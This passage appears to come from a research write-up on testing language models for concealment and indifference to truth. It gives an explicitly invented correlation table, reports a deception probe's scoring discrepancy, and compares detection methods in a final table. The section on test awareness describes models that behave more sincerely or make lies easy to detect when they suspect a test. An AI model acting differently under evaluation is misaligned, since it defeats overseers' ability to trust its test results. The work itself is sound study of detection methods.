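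The numbers below are invented for 40 hypothetical models. Each model gets one score for concealment and one for indifference, first from its answers and then from its internal activity. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each score is.

| Invented example | Concealment, answers | Indifference, answers | Concealment, activity | Indifference, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
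| Concealment, answers | (.90) | | | |
| Indifference, answers | .70 | (.88) | | |
| Concealment, activity | .35 | .30 | (.85) | |
| Indifference, activity | .28 | .32 | .65 | (.84) |

The two measures of concealment correlate at .35 and the two measures of indifference at .32, so there is a little convergent validity. But concealment and indifference correlate at .70 when both scores come from answers, and at .65 when both come from activity. The tests therefore mostly measure something that affects both scores from the same method, such as how often a model says false things. If the tests were valid, the two measures of each trait would correlate highly, and concealment and indifference would correlate much less. The correlation between the traits needn't be zero, because a model can conceal on some topics and be indifferent on others.

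No published study appears to have filled in such a table for language models. The human measures of bullshitting showed the same weakness when Janičík and Čavojová compared them, and Lin and colleagues' detector failed in a similar way because its score depended on which model was being tested.

How a test is scored can also distort its results. An influential 2025 study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold differently from how the paper described it. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

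### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it notices that someone is testing it. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because that question might itself have made the models suspicious, the team also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It often answered "AI safety researcher" for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

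These answers don't show that the models behave differently on MASK, since the models may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks. But the answers make it hard to assume that a model answers the same way in a test as it would elsewhere.

Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect in a test and tell subtler ones in real use, though they know of no direct study of this. A test of indifference could also fail if a chatbot merely behaves more carefully when there are signs of a test. It might check the weather report before it answers and appear sincere, then return to its usual sales pitch with real customers. Petrocelli's students likewise reported more regard for evidence when they expected a critical reader.

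Researchers could also test an indifferent organism on obviously artificial prompts and on prompts copied from real customer conversations. If the organism looked sincere only on the artificial ones, the test would be unsafe to use on a model whose state they didn't know.

### What each test predicts

The table gives the expected result of each test for a model that is sincere (a), conceals what it knows (b), ignores what it knows (c) or has no record (d). An entry such as "b–c" refers to the pair of profiles that a test can or cannot separate. The predictions for (c) are the least certain, because no one has checked them on a suitable model organism.

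| Test | (a) Sincere | (b) Conceals | (c) Ignores its record | (d) No record | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about its own habits | Any score | Any score | Any score | Any score | None | All six pairs |
| Invented and rare real terms, with a separate question on whether each exists | Explains terms it takes to be real | Also explains terms it takes to be invented, if that suits it | Explains terms whether or not it takes them to be real | Explains terms but can't tell which exist | a–b, a–c, b–d, c–d | a–d, b–c |
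| Bullshit Index | Near 0 | Near 0 if it always lies, higher if it lies selectively | Near 1 | Near 1, or meaningless | a–b (by the sign of the correlation), a–c, a–d; also b–c and b–d if (b) always lies | c–d; also b–c and b–d if (b) lies selectively |
| Neutral question, then pressure towards a falsehood | Gives the same answer | Contradicts its neutral answer | Contradicts its neutral answer | Has no steady neutral answer | All except b–c | b–c |
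| Forced choice, first neutral and then with a reason to mislead | High score both times | High, then below chance, or at chance if it is careful | High, then about chance | About chance both times | All, if (b) falls below chance | b–c, if (b) imitates a guesser |
| Length of reasoning | Shorter | Longer | Unknown | Unknown | a–b, on average | The other five pairs |
| Three-way truth probe or recognition test | Finds a record | Finds a record | Finds a record | Finds none | a–d, b–d, c–d | a–b, a–c, b–c |
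| Lie probe | Silent | Fires on lies, may miss misleading truths | Fires on falsehoods only if its record is active | Silent | a–b, b–d; also a–c and c–d if the record in (c) is active, or b–c if it isn't | a–d; also b–c if the record in (c) is active, or a–c and c–d if it isn't |
| Changing the record, with a neutral question as a check | Reply follows the record | Reply reverses, or only its details change | Reply stays the same | Nothing to change | All, unless (b) repeats one sentence | b–c, if (b) repeats one sentence |
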